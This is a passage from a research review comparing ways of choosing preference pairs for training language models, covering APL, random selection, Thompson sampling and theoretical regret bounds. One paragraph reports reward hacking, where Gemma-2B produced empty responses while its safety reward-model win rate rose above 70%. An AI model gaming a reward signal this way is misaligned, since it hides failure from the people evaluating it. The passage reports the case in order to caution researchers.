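The experiments used four models with about two to seven billion parameters, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or general instruction following. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each combination ran three times in batches of 64.

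Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With GPT-5 or one of its smaller versions as the judge, it was ahead in all six. These are some of the results, with the change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks alongside:

| Task, model and judge | Random win rate | APL win rate | Random accuracy change | APL accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
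| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

In the third row, some random runs collapsed, losing much of the model's general ability, while the APL runs stayed stable. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make fragile training more reliable. In the fourth row, however, the APL runs were the unstable ones. Three runs per combination are too few to tell how often either method fails.

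A model could also fail while its win rate is high. In one harmlessness experiment, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate under a safety reward model rose above 70%. A comparison of selection rules that reports only such win rates could therefore rank highest the rule that leads to the fastest exploitation of the reward model.

Each cycle of selection and training took about 181 seconds with APL, compared with 9 for random selection. That is a large increase when a computer supplies the labels, but at an assumed processor price of $3 an hour, the extra three minutes cost about 14 cents. A project that pays people for labels could afford this if the labels were noticeably better, but in these experiments they usually weren't.

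The study gives little direct evidence about Thompson sampling, because APL has no posterior over reward models. Its first stage favours prompts with high entropy, but a request for a poem may have high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the reward model can already predict which kind raters like. The second stage favours pairs for which the model predicts a clear winner. A lack of benefit from these two filters doesn't show that an ensemble would fail.

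SEA's experiments support this distinction. APL learned much faster than random selection on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion. SEA, which unlike APL uses an ensemble, kept its advantage at both sizes. But the Pythia models are older than those Oh and colleagues used, so these results might not hold for current models.

### Why random sampling can be enough

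*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why simple methods may need few labels. "Greedy" means fitting one reward model to the comparisons and making high-scoring responses more likely, with no bonus for uncertainty. The language model still samples its responses, so greedy collection is closer to random selection than to always showing the two top-scoring responses.

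The method also limits how far the language model can move from its starting point. If all scores lie between −B and B, and η sets how strongly the model follows them, the probability of any response can change by at most a factor of e^(2ηB). With B = 3 and η = 1, the factor is about 403. A response that the original model writes once in 1,000 attempts will still appear at least once in about 400,000. Random sampling therefore never stops exploring, although it may try some responses very rarely.

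Kang measures the regret of the response that the reward model ranks first. This regret, summed over all rounds, stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. This requires that the true reward function is one the model can learn, and that the best response to every prompt is better than all the others by at least some fixed amount. Once the estimated scores are accurate enough to rank the best response first, their remaining errors add no regret.

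A second theorem covers the case where all labels come from the original model, which amounts to one large batch. Expected regret then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If the first 10,000 labels reduced the bound to a tenth of its starting value, another 10,000 would reduce it to about a hundredth. A good final choice therefore doesn't always require frequent updates.

Neither theorem shows that random selection is as fast as Thompson sampling. The rate of improvement depends on constants that could be very unfavourable, especially if good responses are rare. Real prompts also often have several almost equally good responses, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed gap. The theorems show that random sampling can eventually find the best response under certain conditions, but active selection might still need far fewer labels.

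### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in too many ways for their results to be compared directly:

| Study | Batch | Candidates for each prompt | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 32 | 100 from one fixed model | Picking the best of 100 responses | Double Thompson sampling far better than random |
| Liu and colleagues | 128 | 20 from the current model | The trained language model | Thompson sampling plus an uncertain rival better than random |
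| Melikidze and colleagues | 64 | 30 from thirty models | Language and reward models on benchmarks | Double Thompson sampling worse than random, reversed version better |
| Oh and colleagues | 64 | Several from the current model | The trained language model | APL seldom better than random |

Much of the disagreement over double Thompson sampling probably comes from differences in how studies use the labels. The method asks raters to compare leading candidates, and those comparisons help a reward model pick the best of 100 responses. DPO learns more from pairs that contain a strong response and a weak one. In both studies that tested double Thompson sampling and trained a language model with DPO, another rule produced a better final model.

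Random pairs are also a stronger baseline in some studies than in others. With thirty very different models, random pairs had an average score gap of 0.96, three and a half times the gap in pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling. In the 2024 experiment, both random responses came from the same small model, so a random pair was probably less useful.

A strong starting model doesn't rule out large gains from active selection. Melikidze and colleagues trained a model from the Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, and it improved nearly three times as much with reversed sampling as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models have already learned so much that they need little steering, which leaves little for active selection to improve, and this may be true of some tasks.

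Good uncertainty estimates may matter more. Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their estimates and found that the ensemble predicted single choices about as well as one reward model, but was much better at predicting related choices together. Neither APL nor random selection uses this kind of uncertainty estimate. Melikidze and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had already trained as a reward model. It could recognise good responses early, which would leave less for double Thompson sampling to discover.

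The change of method between 2024 and 2026 is harder to interpret. The earlier study found double Thompson sampling clearly better than infomax. In 2026, Asghari, who worked on both studies, and colleagues used a rule much like infomax and reported no comparison with double Thompson sampling. The language model in the later study improved during collection, so fewer of its candidates may have been poor responses that waste an infomax query. SEA's results also suggest that uncertain pairs are better for training a language model. Either reason could justify the change, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm it.

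None of the four studies collected choices from people as it ran, but Melo and colleagues used existing human labels. On their Reddit data, selecting by uncertainty score did no better than selecting at random until they added a bonus for varied prompts.

Large batches could also change the ranking. Random selection never uses earlier answers, so a bigger batch doesn't make its choice of pairs worse. Thompson sampling's choices could get worse, because a batch of thousands relies on an older posterior and uses each ensemble member many times. All four studies used batches of 128 or fewer, so even the large gains over random pairs may shrink when a project sends thousands of queries at once.
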